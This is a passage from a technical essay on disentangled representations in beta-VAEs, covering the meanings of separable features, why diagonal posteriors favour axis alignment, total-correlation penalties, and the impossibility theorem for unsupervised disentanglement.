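The number r measures how large someone's feet are for their height. Two people who both have a foot size of 1, but heights of 0.5 and 1.5, have r values of 1.0 and about −0.33. Because they differ in height and r, their meet would drop both dimensions and lose the foot size they share. Independence is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a dimension to be droppable.

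### One dimension for each factor

The usual definition of a disentangled code matches latent dimensions to factors. Higgins and colleagues divide this into modularity, where each dimension encodes at most one factor, and compactness, where each factor occupies only one dimension. They report that researchers agree that disentanglement requires modularity but disagree about whether it requires compactness. Without modularity, dropping a dimension to remove one feature may also remove part of another that belongs to the concept. Without compactness, other dimensions may still encode the dropped feature.

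The mixed code has neither property, and trained networks produce codes like it. In *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*, Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019) trained VAEs on pictures of a circle in varying positions, using a decoder that receives each pixel's coordinates as well as the code. Even in the run with the worst disentanglement score, the encoder mapped a grid of positions to a nearly regular grid of codes. The score was low because it penalises rotation relative to the latent axes. Another network, with a standard decoder, folded its position code back on itself along the latent axes, which the score did not penalise. In a folded code, distant positions can have similar codes, so a meet might treat them as alike.

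The blog post *Disentanglement != Axis Alignment*, by Yordan Hristov, tests a case very close to the toy room. The images varied only in object colour and background colour. After 100 rounds of training with beta at 1, each of the two most informative dimensions in the example network changed both colours. But the codes formed a rotated square, and moving along the rotated directions changed one colour at a time. After 300 rounds, the square in the example was aligned with the latent dimensions. A standard traversal of the network after 100 rounds would have made it look entangled, although each colour already had its own direction.

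For some factors, compactness is the wrong goal. If one dimension records a rotation angle from 0 to 360 degrees, images at 1 and 359 degrees look almost identical but get very different values, so a meet of the two would drop orientation. Two dimensions that record the cosine and sine avoid this, because neither value differs by more than 0.04 between the two images. But a system has to keep or drop them as a pair, like the two rotation dimensions in the first beta-VAE experiments, because a cosine of 0.5 on its own still narrows the angle to 60 or 300 degrees. The pair also fails the independence test, since their squares always add up to 1.

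### Parts that transform independently

Higgins and colleagues avoid having to count dimensions by defining disentanglement through change. Their example is a single object on a grid, which can move horizontally or vertically and change colour in steps around a circle of hues. An object that leaves one edge of the grid reappears at the opposite edge. The possible changes form a group, which means, roughly, that we can combine any two of them and undo any one. This group, G, is a direct product of three smaller groups:

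G = Gₓ × Gᵧ × G_c

Every change combines a horizontal move, a vertical move and a colour change, and their order does not matter.

Let f(w) be the code for a state of the world w, obtained by rendering the state as an image and encoding it. The definition requires that each change g has a counterpart in the space of codes, such that:

g · f(w) = f(g · w)

Changing the code must give the same result as changing the world and encoding the new image. The code must also divide into parts, each of which changes under one of the smaller groups and stays fixed under the others. In the toy room, repainting the wall would change only the wall-colour part.

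This definition is the closest to what Clark and colleagues need. Higgins and colleagues write that later tasks may safely ignore parts of such a code to form abstractions. The parts need not line up with the latent dimensions, so the mixed code meets the definition. Its wall-colour part is the direction in which p rises and q falls by the same amount. The factors may be correlated, because the definition concerns what happens when a factor changes, not which values usually occur together. A part may also have several dimensions. For example, Higgins and colleagues construct a code that places each of the three circular factors on its own circle, using two real numbers for each. The VAE they trained on the grid instead put each factor on a line, which separated the factors but did not preserve their wraparound.

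Some factors that seem distinct are not separable under this definition. If we turn a book by 90 degrees about one axis and then about another, its final orientation depends on the order of the turns. Rotations about three axes therefore do not form a direct product, and Higgins and colleagues conclude that they belong in a single part. A system could drop orientation as a whole and keep colour, but it could not drop the rotation about one axis without affecting the rest.

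The definition also depends on a prior choice of groups. Horizontal and vertical position could form one group or two, and some divisions mix position with colour. Higgins and colleagues assume that a natural division is given, and suggest that an agent might discover one by acting on the world. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that learning such a representation requires this interaction. A standard beta-VAE trains on separate still images, so it never observes a change directly. The examples also keep object identity fixed while position and colour change. To drop identity, as in the concept of a blue thing of any kind, we would have to count swapping one object for another as a transformation too.

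### Factors readable along a fixed direction

In the last sense, dimensions are separable if a simple readout can recover them. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) calls a code abstract if a rule learned in one context carries over to another. Its example is berries that vary in colour and shape. If the code is linear, colour always changes it in the same direction, so a rule that separates red from blue berries of one shape also works for another shape.

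By contrast, suppose a code has four numbers, one for each combination of red or blue with round or long, and only the matching number is 1. A rule for telling colour, learned from round berries, could subtract the blue-round number from the red-round number. For any long berry both numbers are zero, so the rule gives zero whether the berry is red or blue. The code contains the colour of every berry, but not in a form that is independent of shape.

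The mixed code passes this test because the earlier formula for wall colour and the formula (p + q)/√2 for object colour both work in every room. The formulas would still hold if the colours were correlated. For a circular factor, the cosine and sine can each have a fixed direction, but the angle cannot be a linear function of them.

Deleting the direction used to read a factor may not remove that factor from the code. Suppose z₁ = c and z₂ = c + w, where c is the object's colour and w is the wall's. We can read the wall's colour as z₂ − z₁, but deleting the component of the code along that direction leaves a multiple of z₁ + z₂ = 2c + w, which still depends on the wall. To remove the wall's colour, we need to delete the direction in which the code moves when only the wall changes. Here that direction is z₂, and dropping it leaves z₁, which still gives the object's colour.

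### The orientation of squares and ellipses

A square looks the same after a 90-degree turn, but an ellipse looks the same only after a 180-degree turn. As a result, no orientation code can be complete for both shapes and also independent of shape. Squares at 0 and 90 degrees produce the same image, so they must have the same orientation code. If the code does not depend on shape, ellipses at 0 and 90 degrees must also share a code, even though one lies flat and the other stands upright. Better training cannot solve this problem, because it comes from the images themselves.

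One alternative is to record orientation as the fraction of its cycle that each shape has turned through. If all orientations are equally common, this fraction is statistically independent of shape. But a tilt of 20 degrees is 0.22 of a square's cycle and 0.11 of an ellipse's. These values differ by more than an epsilon of 0.1, so the meet of a square and an ellipse that are both tilted by 20 degrees would drop orientation. The same fraction would also correspond to different tilts for different shapes, so a concept that kept the fraction and dropped shape would not specify a tilt. The tree of dependent features described earlier handles this better, by giving each shape its own orientation dimensions.

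The table compares how the five meanings treat these cases.

| Meaning of "separable" | Factors rotated by 45° | Correlated factors that can vary alone | Angle as cosine and sine | One orientation code for squares and ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can attend to each dimension alone | Fails if the original axes are special | Can pass | Depends on the perceiver, not the code | Depends on the perceiver, not the code |
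| Dimensions are statistically independent | Passes for equal Gaussians | Fails | Fails within the pair | Can pass with a rescaled angle |
| One dimension per factor, one factor per dimension | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Each part responds to one kind of change | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Each factor has a fixed reading direction | Passes | Passes | Passes for cosine and sine, not the angle | Fails |

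### Coordinates, directions and subspaces

In the rotated case, images A and B have the same object colour but differ on both p and q, so their meet drops both dimensions and loses that colour.

Forcing the system to keep either p or q does not help. If the two colours are independent and equally variable, p has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each. Keeping p and dropping q therefore preserves half of the variance in the object's colour and leaks half of the variance in the wall's. For standard Gaussian colours, the leak is half a bit of information about the wall. The resulting concept is also wrong, because a range of p around 0.21 that covers image A also covers a room in which the object and the wall have swapped colours.

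We can form an abstraction by removing a direction instead of a coordinate. If we remove the wall-colour direction from the mixed code, we keep (p + q)/√2, which is −1.20 for image A and about −1.15 for image B. This recovers the object colour that the images share and discards the wall colour. The same method works for a subspace, such as the plane that contains the cosine and sine of an angle. Features therefore need to align with the latent axes only if we form abstractions by dropping coordinates.

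This reply is right, but the system has to know the directions. A rotation in two dimensions has one unknown angle, while a general rotation in ten has 45. Hristov suggests principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the codes vary most. PCA can recover the factors if they spread the codes by different amounts. If both factors spread the codes equally, as in a perfect square, the codes vary by the same amount in every direction, so PCA cannot single out the pair of perpendicular directions that matches the factors.

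The system also cannot work out the directions from the two images it is comparing. Any two codes lie on a straight line, so we can always rotate the axes until the codes differ on only one. If the meet could use any axes, every pair of images would appear to have nearly everything in common. The directions have to be fixed beforehand, perhaps by labels or by examples in which only one factor changes. An aligned code would supply the directions without labels or such examples.

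Dropping therefore imposes the following conditions:

1. The code contains every factor that the concept keeps.
2. The system knows which part of the code belongs to each factor. To drop coordinates, each part must consist of one or more whole coordinates.
3. Removing a part removes all the information about its factor, except what the remaining factors imply through correlation.
4. Removing a part takes away nothing that the remaining factors need.
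5. The remaining parts keep the same meaning whatever the value of the dropped factor.
6. For a meet that compares distances, similar values of a factor lie close together in its part of the code, and dissimilar values lie further apart.

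## How the beta-VAE objective can separate features

The prior of a beta-VAE has no preferred axes, so an encoder could rotate every code by 45 degrees, and a decoder that reversed the rotation would reconstruct the images just as well. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) prove in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* that such rotations do not change the probability the model assigns to the data, which a VAE maximises only approximately. If a beta-VAE aligns its latent dimensions with generative factors, the cause must lie in how it approximates that probability. Later methods add a separate penalty on dependence between dimensions.

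### Noisy codes and limited capacity

Burgess and colleagues treat each latent dimension as a noisy channel, which adds random error to whatever it carries. The KL penalty discourages the encoder from spreading the means apart or shrinking the noise, so the posteriors of different images overlap.

Suppose room A has a mean of 0.4 on some dimension and room B has a mean of 0.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. If a code of 0.45 is sampled for room B, it is more probable under room A's posterior, so the decoder's best output for that code looks more like room A. The resulting reconstruction error is small if A has a red wall and B an orange one, but large if B's wall is blue. For a given amount of overlap, reconstruction error is therefore lowest when similar images are next to each other.

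This arrangement helps a meet, which relies on similar values having similar codes. But the similarity is in pixels, and the arrangement doesn't determine the directions of the axes, because rotating the whole code keeps neighbours together. Burgess and colleagues accept this and add a second hypothesis, that factors separate because they improve the reconstruction by different amounts.

Their example is dSprites, a set of images of white shapes on a black background. If the decoder draws a shape even a few pixels from its true position, the original image becomes much less probable, so position is worth encoding first. Each further gain in precision about position improves reconstruction less, until information about size improves it more. From then on, the network does best with a low noise level for position and a higher one for size. A diagonal posterior has one noise level per latent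 dimension, so it can give the two factors different precision only if they occupy different dimensions.

To test the order in which a model encodes factors, Burgess and colleagues trained a model that received the true factors as input and learned how much noise to add to each. During training, they raised the total information from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, the model used only horizontal and vertical position, in equal shares. The images it generated had the right location at 3.1 nats, the right size at 7.3, the right shape at 15.4 and the right rotation at 23.8.

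The experiment confirms that the model encodes factors in order of how much they affect the pixels. It can't confirm the claim about alignment, because the model received the factors already separated. Horizontal and vertical position also contributed equally, so the argument from differences in contribution doesn't explain why the model would align with those two axes rather than a pair of diagonals.

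Burgess and colleagues turned the idea into a training schedule. In place of a fixed beta, their objective holds the KL divergence close to a target, C:

E[log p(x|z)] − γ |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|

"Understanding disentangling in β-VAE" set γ to 1,000, large enough to keep the divergence near its target, C, and raised C steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. Unlike a high fixed beta, which restricts the code throughout training and blurs the images, this schedule restricts the code only at first. The model can therefore encode the factors with the largest effects in their own dimensions before it encodes the others.

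On a coloured version of dSprites, single latent dimensions controlled position, size, shape and rotation, and three more controlled colour. The reconstructions looked almost the same as the originals. This improved on the first beta-VAE experiments, where shape had no dimension of its own, although the evidence consists only of traversals. On images of chairs, each traversal changed one or a few recognisable qualities, such as leg style, but Burgess and colleagues say it is unclear what the right axes would be. Someone also has to choose the schedule's final capacity. If it had stopped at 15 nats, the code would probably have contained little information about rotation.

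### The diagonal posterior

Burgess and colleagues suspected that the diagonal posterior was responsible for alignment, and Rolínek and colleagues worked out how. Their argument uses the decoder's Jacobian, a table with one row per pixel and one column per latent dimension. Each entry is the rate at which one pixel changes with one latent dimension, so a column shows how a small step along that dimension changes the whole image.

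Two columns are orthogonal if multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero. In the toy room, the columns for wall colour and object colour are orthogonal because the two colours alter different pixels. In the mixed code, p and q each alter both sets of pixels, so their columns are orthogonal only if the two colours have equally large effects on the image.

Let c₁ and c₂ be the two columns, and let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the noise in the code. To a close approximation, the noise adds an expected squared error to the image of:

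σ₁²‖c₁‖² + σ₂²‖c₂‖²

The network could reduce this error by making both standard deviations smaller, but that would increase the KL penalty. In an active dimension σ is small, so the noise affects the KL divergence almost entirely through the term −½ ln σ². A fixed KL penalty therefore fixes the product σ₁σ₂. For a given product, the error is smallest when both dimensions add the same amount, which requires less noise in the dimension with the longer column. The total error is then 2σ₁σ₂‖c₁‖‖c₂‖.

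The remaining step is to minimize the product of the column lengths. Rotating the code changes these lengths but not the area of the parallelogram that the two columns span. The product is never smaller than this area and equals it only when the columns are orthogonal, so minimizing the error requires orthogonal columns.

Suppose a step in wall colour changes the image by a length of 2 and a step in object colour changes it by a length of 1. In the aligned code, the product of the column lengths is 2. After a 45-degree rotation, both columns have a squared length of 2.5, so the product is 2.5 and the noise causes 25% more reconstruction error for the same KL penalty. If both steps changed the image by a length of 2, the product would be 4 at every angle, and no rotation would be better than another.

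Rolínek and colleagues extend the proof to many dimensions and to non-linear decoders, which they treat as approximately linear near each image's code. They assume that every dimension is either precise or inactive. This assumption simplifies the KL formula, and in their tests the simplified formula stayed within 3% of the true value for over 90% of training.

They also trained a beta-VAE whose posterior allowed correlations between dimensions. On dSprites, its disentanglement score was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for the standard version. Its decoder's distance from orthogonality was 1.73, where 0 is perfect, compared with 1.86 for a random decoder and 0.76 for the standard one. Both versions had a KL penalty, so the penalty alone can't explain the alignment. The diagonal posterior matters, even though Kingma and Welling adopted it only for convenience.

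### A linear example

With a linear encoder and decoder, we can calculate exactly what training keeps. Suppose that images differ only in the wall's shade of grey and the object's shade of grey, and that both shades have the same spread. If the wall covers four times as many pixels as the object, it produces four times as much variance in the image, so let the variances be 4 and 1. The two shades change the image in orthogonal directions because the wall and the object occupy different pixels. Let the decoder noise, the model's allowance for differences between its output and the real image, have a variance of 0.5.

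Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, find the best solution for such models. A factor survives only if:

variance of the factor > β × variance of the decoder noise

The beta-VAE objective subtracts beta for each nat of information in the code, so encoding a factor helps only if it raises the log-probability of the image by more than beta per nat. If the code carries R nats about a factor with variance v, the smallest possible squared error is v·e^(−2R), so the first small amount of information reduces the error at a rate of 2v per nat. With a noise variance of 0.5, each unit of squared error lowers the log-probability by 1. The first information about the wall's shade then raises the log-probability at a rate of 8 per nat, and the first information about the object's shade raises it at a rate of 2 per nat. Encoding the object's shade therefore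 improves the objective only when beta is below 2, and encoding the wall's shade does so only when beta is below 8.

| Beta | Beta × noise | Information about wall | Wall's deviation rebuilt | Information about object | Object's deviation rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.04 nats | 87.5% | 0.35 nats | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.35 nats | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

"Deviation rebuilt" is the share of a shade's difference from the average that appears in the decoded image. At beta 1, the decoded image retains both factors. At beta 4, the decoder draws every object in the same average shade, and every wall halfway between its true shade and the average. Raising beta thus removes weak factors and shrinks those that remain.

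The choice of axes depends on the posterior. At beta 1, the ideal posterior for the aligned code has a variance of 0.125 for the wall and 0.5 for the object, with no correlation, so a diagonal posterior can match it exactly. For the mixed code, the ideal posterior has a correlation of 0.6 between p and q. A diagonal posterior cannot represent this correlation, so even the best one makes the objective 0.22 nats per image worse.

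*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) proves that a linear VAE with a diagonal posterior recovers the individual principal components when their variances differ. Without the diagonal restriction, the data determine only the space that the components span. The paper also shows that if the decoder's columns are not orthogonal, a small rotation towards orthogonality always improves the objective, so a linear VAE can't get stuck in a code that mixes the components.

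If the wall and the object covered equally many pixels, both variances would be 4. The ideal posterior would then have a variance of 0.125 in every direction and no correlation at any angle, so the mixed and aligned codes would do equally well. If the variances were 4 and 3.9, rotating the code by 45 degrees would worsen the objective by less than 0.0001 nats per image, so training would have only a very weak signal for aligning the code.

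Beta and the noise variance appear in the survival rule only as a product. Lucas and colleagues point out that, for a decoder with Gaussian noise, changing beta has the same effect on training as changing the noise variance, given a suitable learning rate. A beta-VAE with a beta of 4 and a noise variance of 0.5 behaves like an ordinary VAE with a noise variance of 2. Raising beta therefore amounts to assuming that the images are noisier than they are, which explains the blurry reconstructions and casts doubt on the idea that beta specifically encourages disentanglement.

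The survival rule holds up fairly well beyond linear networks. Wang and Ziyin trained non-linear networks with five latent dimensions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The linear theory predicted that the dimensions would vanish one at a time as beta rose from about 2.6 to 5.1, and the last one vanished at around 5. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive, without assuming linearity, that total collapse occurs once the noise variance exceeds the largest variance along any direction in the data. The code then carries no information. In their synthetic data the largest variance was 1, and the KL divergence fell to zero when the noise variance reached 1.

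Training therefore discards features that cause little variation in the pixels, before any concept requires dropping them. Someone who forms the concept of a red-walled room drops the object's colour for that concept only and can still use it to form the concept of a red suitcase, whereas a beta-VAE that discards the object's colour loses it for every concept. Which features are lost also depends on arbitrary details of the images. If the object's shades had twice the spread, their variance would be 4 and the object's colour would survive as well as the wall's.

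Wang and Ziyin argue that losing some dimensions can be good because it removes noise and may help the model generalise. That is reasonable when the weak directions are noise, but the rule can't distinguish noise from a small feature that matters. Lucas and colleagues suggest learning the noise variance during training, so that it can fall as the reconstructions improve, allowing the model to encode weaker factors. Wang and Ziyin reply that this isn't enough, because they find that an ordinary VAE can still collapse completely on some datasets. They find that ruling this out requires a beta below 1, whereas proponents of disentanglement usually recommend a beta above 1.

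### Non-linear decoders

A neural network's decoder is not linear, so its Jacobian changes from one code to another. Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, show that the choice of posterior still acts as a hidden penalty on the decoder's derivatives. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, gives an exact equation for the best Gaussian posterior:

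Σ⁻¹ = I + E[JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH] / (βη²)

Here Σ is the posterior's covariance, I is the identity matrix, J is the Jacobian, d(z) is the decoder's output, H contains the decoder's second derivatives, η² is the noise variance, and E is the average over codes drawn from the posterior. The entries of JᵀJ are the dot products of J's columns, so JᵀJ is diagonal when the columns are orthogonal. If Σ is diagonal, its inverse is too, which pushes the right-hand side toward being diagonal.

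The equation is exact, but it does not strictly imply disentanglement. It constrains only an average, so positive overlap between two columns at one code could offset negative overlap at another. The Jacobian and curvature terms could also cancel each other. The constraint applies only where the posteriors place codes, leaving the gaps between them unconstrained. Allen suggests that these qualifications may explain why disentanglement is inconsistent in practice.

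They also suggest that a higher beta widens the posteriors, so each one imposes the constraint over a larger region and neighbouring regions overlap more. Allen's *Disentangling Disentanglement* compares beta to a glue that determines how close two data points must be before their codes merge. If beta is too high, the codes of distinct images merge and the differences between the images are lost.

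Allen tested the role of the posterior on dSprites, averaging several runs at each setting. With diagonal posteriors, disentanglement scores and the orthogonality of the columns generally rose with beta. With full posteriors, neither showed a clear trend. Allen also found that lowering beta from 1 to 0.001 during training produced sharp images and good disentanglement. Like Burgess and colleagues' schedule, this one starts with a tight restriction and then relaxes it.

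Allen's definition of disentanglement requires each latent dimension to control a statistically independent component of the generated images. To meet it, the columns must be orthogonal, and the length of each column must depend only on its own latent dimension. Ordinary factors can violate the second condition. For example, moving a large square changes more pixels than moving a small one, so the length of the column for position depends on size, even though most people would consider position and size separate factors.

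Some factors don't have orthogonal effects either. Suppose that the brightness of a lamp and the paint on the wall vary independently across rooms. Both change the wall's pixels, so their columns overlap. A bright wall could mean a strong lamp or pale paint, so if we see a bright wall and learn that the lamp is weak, pale paint becomes more likely. The two factors are therefore dependent given the picture.

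Sikka, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE*, argue from this kind of case that raising beta pushes the latent variables towards independence given the image, which generally conflicts with independence across the dataset. They prove that a higher beta never improves the reconstruction term, and that with a fixed decoder the posterior is most accurate when beta is 1. When the decoder is trained too, they find that accuracy first improves and then worsens as beta rises. On this account, each problem has a best value of beta.

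### Splitting the KL penalty

Rolínek and colleagues note that orthogonality does not directly encourage independence between latent dimensions, so it made sense for newer methods to add a term that does. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, argue that the KL penalty already contains such a term.

Their argument uses the averaged posterior, q(z), which is the distribution of codes that we get by picking an image at random and drawing a code from its posterior. For a single image n, we can expand the ratio inside the KL divergence:

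q(z|n)/p(z) = [q(z|n)/q(z)] × [q(z)/∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)] × ∏ⱼ [q(zⱼ)/p(zⱼ)]

The extra factors cancel, so the equation holds whenever the prior treats the dimensions as independent. Taking logarithms and averaging over images and codes gives:

average KL = I(z; n) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The term I(z; n) is the mutual information between the code and the image, or how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about which image it came from. The middle term is the total correlation, which is zero when the dimensions are statistically independent. The final sum measures how far the distribution of each dimension, taken alone, differs from the prior.

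In the linear example at beta 1, the aligned code carries 1.39 nats. Its averaged posterior is a standard Gaussian, so the total correlation and the final sum are both zero, and the KL penalty consists entirely of mutual information. In contrast, the code for height and foot size has a correlation of 0.8, which gives a total correlation of −½ ln(1 − 0.64), or 0.51 nats.

A beta-VAE multiplies all three parts of the KL term by beta. Chen and colleagues argue that the penalty on total correlation explains the beta-VAE's success, while the penalty on mutual information removes useful information from the code when beta is high. They propose raising only the weight on total correlation.

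In the linear example, applying a beta of 4 only to total correlation would keep both factors, including the object's colour, which the ordinary beta-VAE loses at the same beta. The aligned solution at beta 1 already has a total correlation of zero, so it remains the best solution however heavily we penalise dependence. But the new penalty would add little pressure towards alignment, because the mixed code with its best diagonal posterior has a total correlation of only about 0.02 nats. Mixing two independent Gaussians leaves them almost or entirely independent.

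### Penalties on dependence

Total correlation is hard to measure during training. The density of one code under the averaged posterior depends on the posteriors of every image in the dataset, but a training step uses only a small batch. Averaging over the other images in the batch gives an estimate that is much too low, because a code usually has a high density only under the posterior of its own image.

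FactorVAE, which Kim and Mnih proposed in 2018, uses a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the total correlation. The discriminator is trained to distinguish real codes from artificial ones whose dimensions are independent of each other. If it can't, the dimensions of the real codes are already independent, and if it can, its output provides the estimate that the main network is trained to reduce. The drawback is that this extra network must be continually updated as the encoder changes.

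Chen and colleagues' method, beta-TCVAE, has an equivalent objective but estimates total correlation without a discriminator. For each code, the estimate includes the image that the code came from, with weights adjusted for the sizes of the batch and the dataset. This estimate is biased, but it needs no additional network or settings. They also tried removing the penalty on mutual information and found no significant difference. This supports their view that total correlation is the part worth adjusting, at least on their test data, in which the factors varied independently.

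A third method, DIP-VAE, uses a simpler measure of dependence. *Break The Spell of Total Correlation in β-TCVAE* (Chen, Wang and Zou, 2022) describes it as constraining the moments of the latent distribution, such as variances and covariances. DIP-VAE pushes the covariance between each pair of dimensions towards zero. Covariances are easy to calculate from a batch, so the method doesn't need a discriminator or an estimate of the full density. However, it misses any dependence that leaves the covariances at zero.

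The diamond from the previous section, a rotated square of independent, uniform colours, has zero covariance between its two dimensions but a total correlation of 0.31 nats. A penalty on total correlation would favour rotating it back into a square, while a penalty on covariance would not. However, the KL penalty also rewards each dimension for matching the Gaussian prior. An encoder can transform each uniform colour into a Gaussian, and the total correlation is then zero at every rotation. Penalising dependence therefore can't by itself guarantee that the encoder recovers the true factors.

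All three methods have a problem when the true factors are correlated. A code with separate dimensions for height and foot size has a total correlation of 0.51 nats, so a weight of 4 adds a penalty of about 2 nats per image. The network can avoid this penalty by replacing foot size with r, the height-adjusted measure that kept a shared foot size out of the meet. DIP-VAE has the same problem because the covariance between height and r is zero.

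*Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) points out that in synthetic datasets the true factors are independent by construction. Success on such data is therefore weak evidence that the beta-VAE objective can separate features in photographs.

Applying the penalty to each dimension separately may also be a problem. If two dimensions encode the cosine and sine of an angle, total correlation penalises their dependence, even though together they form a separable subspace. Chen, Wang and Zou argue that under a uniform penalty, a network with too little capacity may split a complex feature across several dimensions as though its parts were independent, while one with too much may blend several independent features in one dimension.

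Their alternative, β-STCVAE, puts neighbouring dimensions into groups of equal size. It penalises dependence between groups but adds no extra penalty for dependence within them. A cosine and sine could therefore stay in the same group, and a system could later drop them together. After training more than 100,000 models on five datasets, Chen, Wang and Zou report that the best group size varied with the capacity of the network and that single dimensions were usually not the best choice. Under this method, each dimension is no longer meant to be dropped on its own. Someone must also choose the group size in advance, and one size is unlikely to suit both a rotation, which needs two dimensions, and a wall colour, which needs only one.

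## What it takes to recover the true factors

Penalizing dependence between latent variables cannot stop a model from mixing two independent Gaussian factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that the same problem arises for any continuous distribution of independent factors, even with unlimited data. To recover the true factors, a method needs a further assumption about how the images arise or information beyond the images.

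### The impossibility theorem

Suppose that images depend on two or more independent factors, z₁ to z_d, which have a joint probability density. The theorem states that infinitely many invertible functions f meet both of these conditions:

1. The transformed factors f(z) have exactly the same distribution as the original factors z.
2. Every transformed factor depends on every original one, so ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is non-zero almost everywhere for all i and j.

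The proof constructs such a function in three steps. First, it converts each factor into a standard Gaussian by replacing each value with the Gaussian value at the same percentile. It then multiplies the Gaussians by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries, which mixes them all but leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Finally, it reverses the percentile conversion, which gives each mixed number the distribution of an original factor. Infinitely many matrices work, and each gives a different function.

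In the toy room, let object colour and wall colour each be uniform between −1 and 1. The matrix in this example replaces two Gaussians with their sum and difference, each divided by √2.

| Step | Original room | Same room, wall repainted |
|---|---|---|
| Object colour, wall colour | 0.60, −0.20 | 0.60, 0.50 |
| Converted to Gaussians | 0.84, −0.25 | 0.84, 0.67 |
| Mixed | 0.42, 0.77 | 1.07, 0.12 |
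| Converted back | 0.32, 0.56 | 0.72, 0.09 |

Only the wall's colour has changed between the two rooms, but both numbers in the last row are different. A meet of the two rooms would therefore lose the object's colour, even though they share it. Yet across all rooms, the mixed codes fill the same square as the true colours, just as evenly. Mixing the colours directly, without converting them to Gaussians and back, would have turned the square into a diamond, which a learner could detect.

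A second decoder could take the mixed numbers, undo the mixing and generate the same images. The two models would then produce the same distribution of images, so a learner that sees only images cannot tell which model is true. A code that is disentangled relative to one model is entangled relative to the other.

Therefore, no method can recover the true factors of every such dataset from independently drawn, unlabelled images. A beta-VAE may still succeed on the toy room or on photographs. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem ignores any structure that real generative processes may have, and that a model may naturally settle on z instead of f(z). Locatello and colleagues conclude that success depends on a match between the model and the data. The model must favour some solutions over others, and the true factors must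 be among those it favours.

The proof covers only independent factors, but Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. Applying f loses no information, because f is invertible.

### Rotations and the beta-VAE objective

The theorem is about distributions of images, but a VAE's objective also depends on the noise in its codes. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* argues that this noise favours smooth codes, in which neighbouring points decode to similar images. Most of the alternatives in the theorem would therefore get a different score from the true factors, with the important exception of rotations.

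The paper proves that rotating the latent space by R leaves the beta-VAE objective unchanged for any beta, if the prior is a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction and the encoder outputs a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance S. The rotated encoder outputs a Gaussian with mean Rμ and covariance RSRᵀ. A decoder that reverses the rotation produces the same reconstruction, and the KL divergence stays the same because rotation doesn't change the prior.

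The objective is invariant to rotation only if the encoder can output the rotated covariance. Rolínek and colleagues found that the usual diagonal posterior prevents this in most cases and so breaks the invariance. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) reports that trained beta-VAEs consistently align with the axes, which would be hard to explain if the objective were invariant to rotation.

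The invariance theorem therefore describes a more flexible model than researchers normally train, and *Disentangling Disentanglement* acknowledges that a diagonal posterior can favour some axes. The effect may still be weak. In the paper's experiments on dSprites, raising beta with the standard prior did not improve disentanglement, and scores varied widely among the 100 networks trained at each setting.

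Changing the prior had more effect. When the prior's variance differed between dimensions, the networks disentangled better at the same reconstruction quality, and learning the variances during training improved the scores further. Priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian also helped, up to a point. All these priors have preferred axes. If one dimension has a much larger prior variance than another and the encoder's noise is the same in both, the first can carry more information, so it is likely to encode an important factor. The paper adds that this does not make the dimension a true factor, though the dimension's meaning is no longer arbitrary.

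Another remedy keeps the standard Gaussian prior and changes the posterior. Kumar and Poole show that if the posterior's dimensions are independent but not Gaussian, a rotation lowers the best achievable score. Independent non-Gaussian variables become dependent when a rotation mixes them, so the encoder can no longer output the rotated posterior. This makes the best solution unique, but that solution may not recover the true factors.

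### Codes that agree and codes that are correct

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, give names to these two properties. A model is statistically identifiable if every successful training run produces the same code, and structurally identifiable if every successful run recovers the true factors. Both definitions allow a small error, ε, and a simple transformation, h, such as reordering the dimensions or flipping their signs:

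- Statistical: ‖f₁(x) − h(f₂(x))‖ ≤ ε for the encoders f₁ and f₂ of any two runs.
- Structural: ‖h(f(x)) − u(x)‖ ≤ ε for the encoder f of any run, where u(x) gives the true factors of image x.

Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because two codes that match the true factors also match each other. The reverse does not hold. Suppose we apply principal component analysis to height and foot size, which have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Every run finds their scaled sum, with a variance of 1.8, and their scaled difference, with a variance of 0.2. Neither component is height or foot size, so we could drop overall body size but could not drop height and keep foot size.

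Forming a concept from particular named features therefore requires structural identifiability. Statistical identifiability is less useful, but it lets us transfer a concept stored as a list of dimensions to keep to a retrained network, once we have matched the two networks' dimensions.

Nelson and colleagues prove that successful runs of a model need only produce the same outputs, as autoencoders do when they reconstruct perfectly, for their codes to agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift. This agreement has an error that depends on how much the decoder distorts small distances, and the error is zero if the decoder preserves them exactly. However, the unknown rotation still prevents us from dropping single dimensions.

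### Independent component analysis after training

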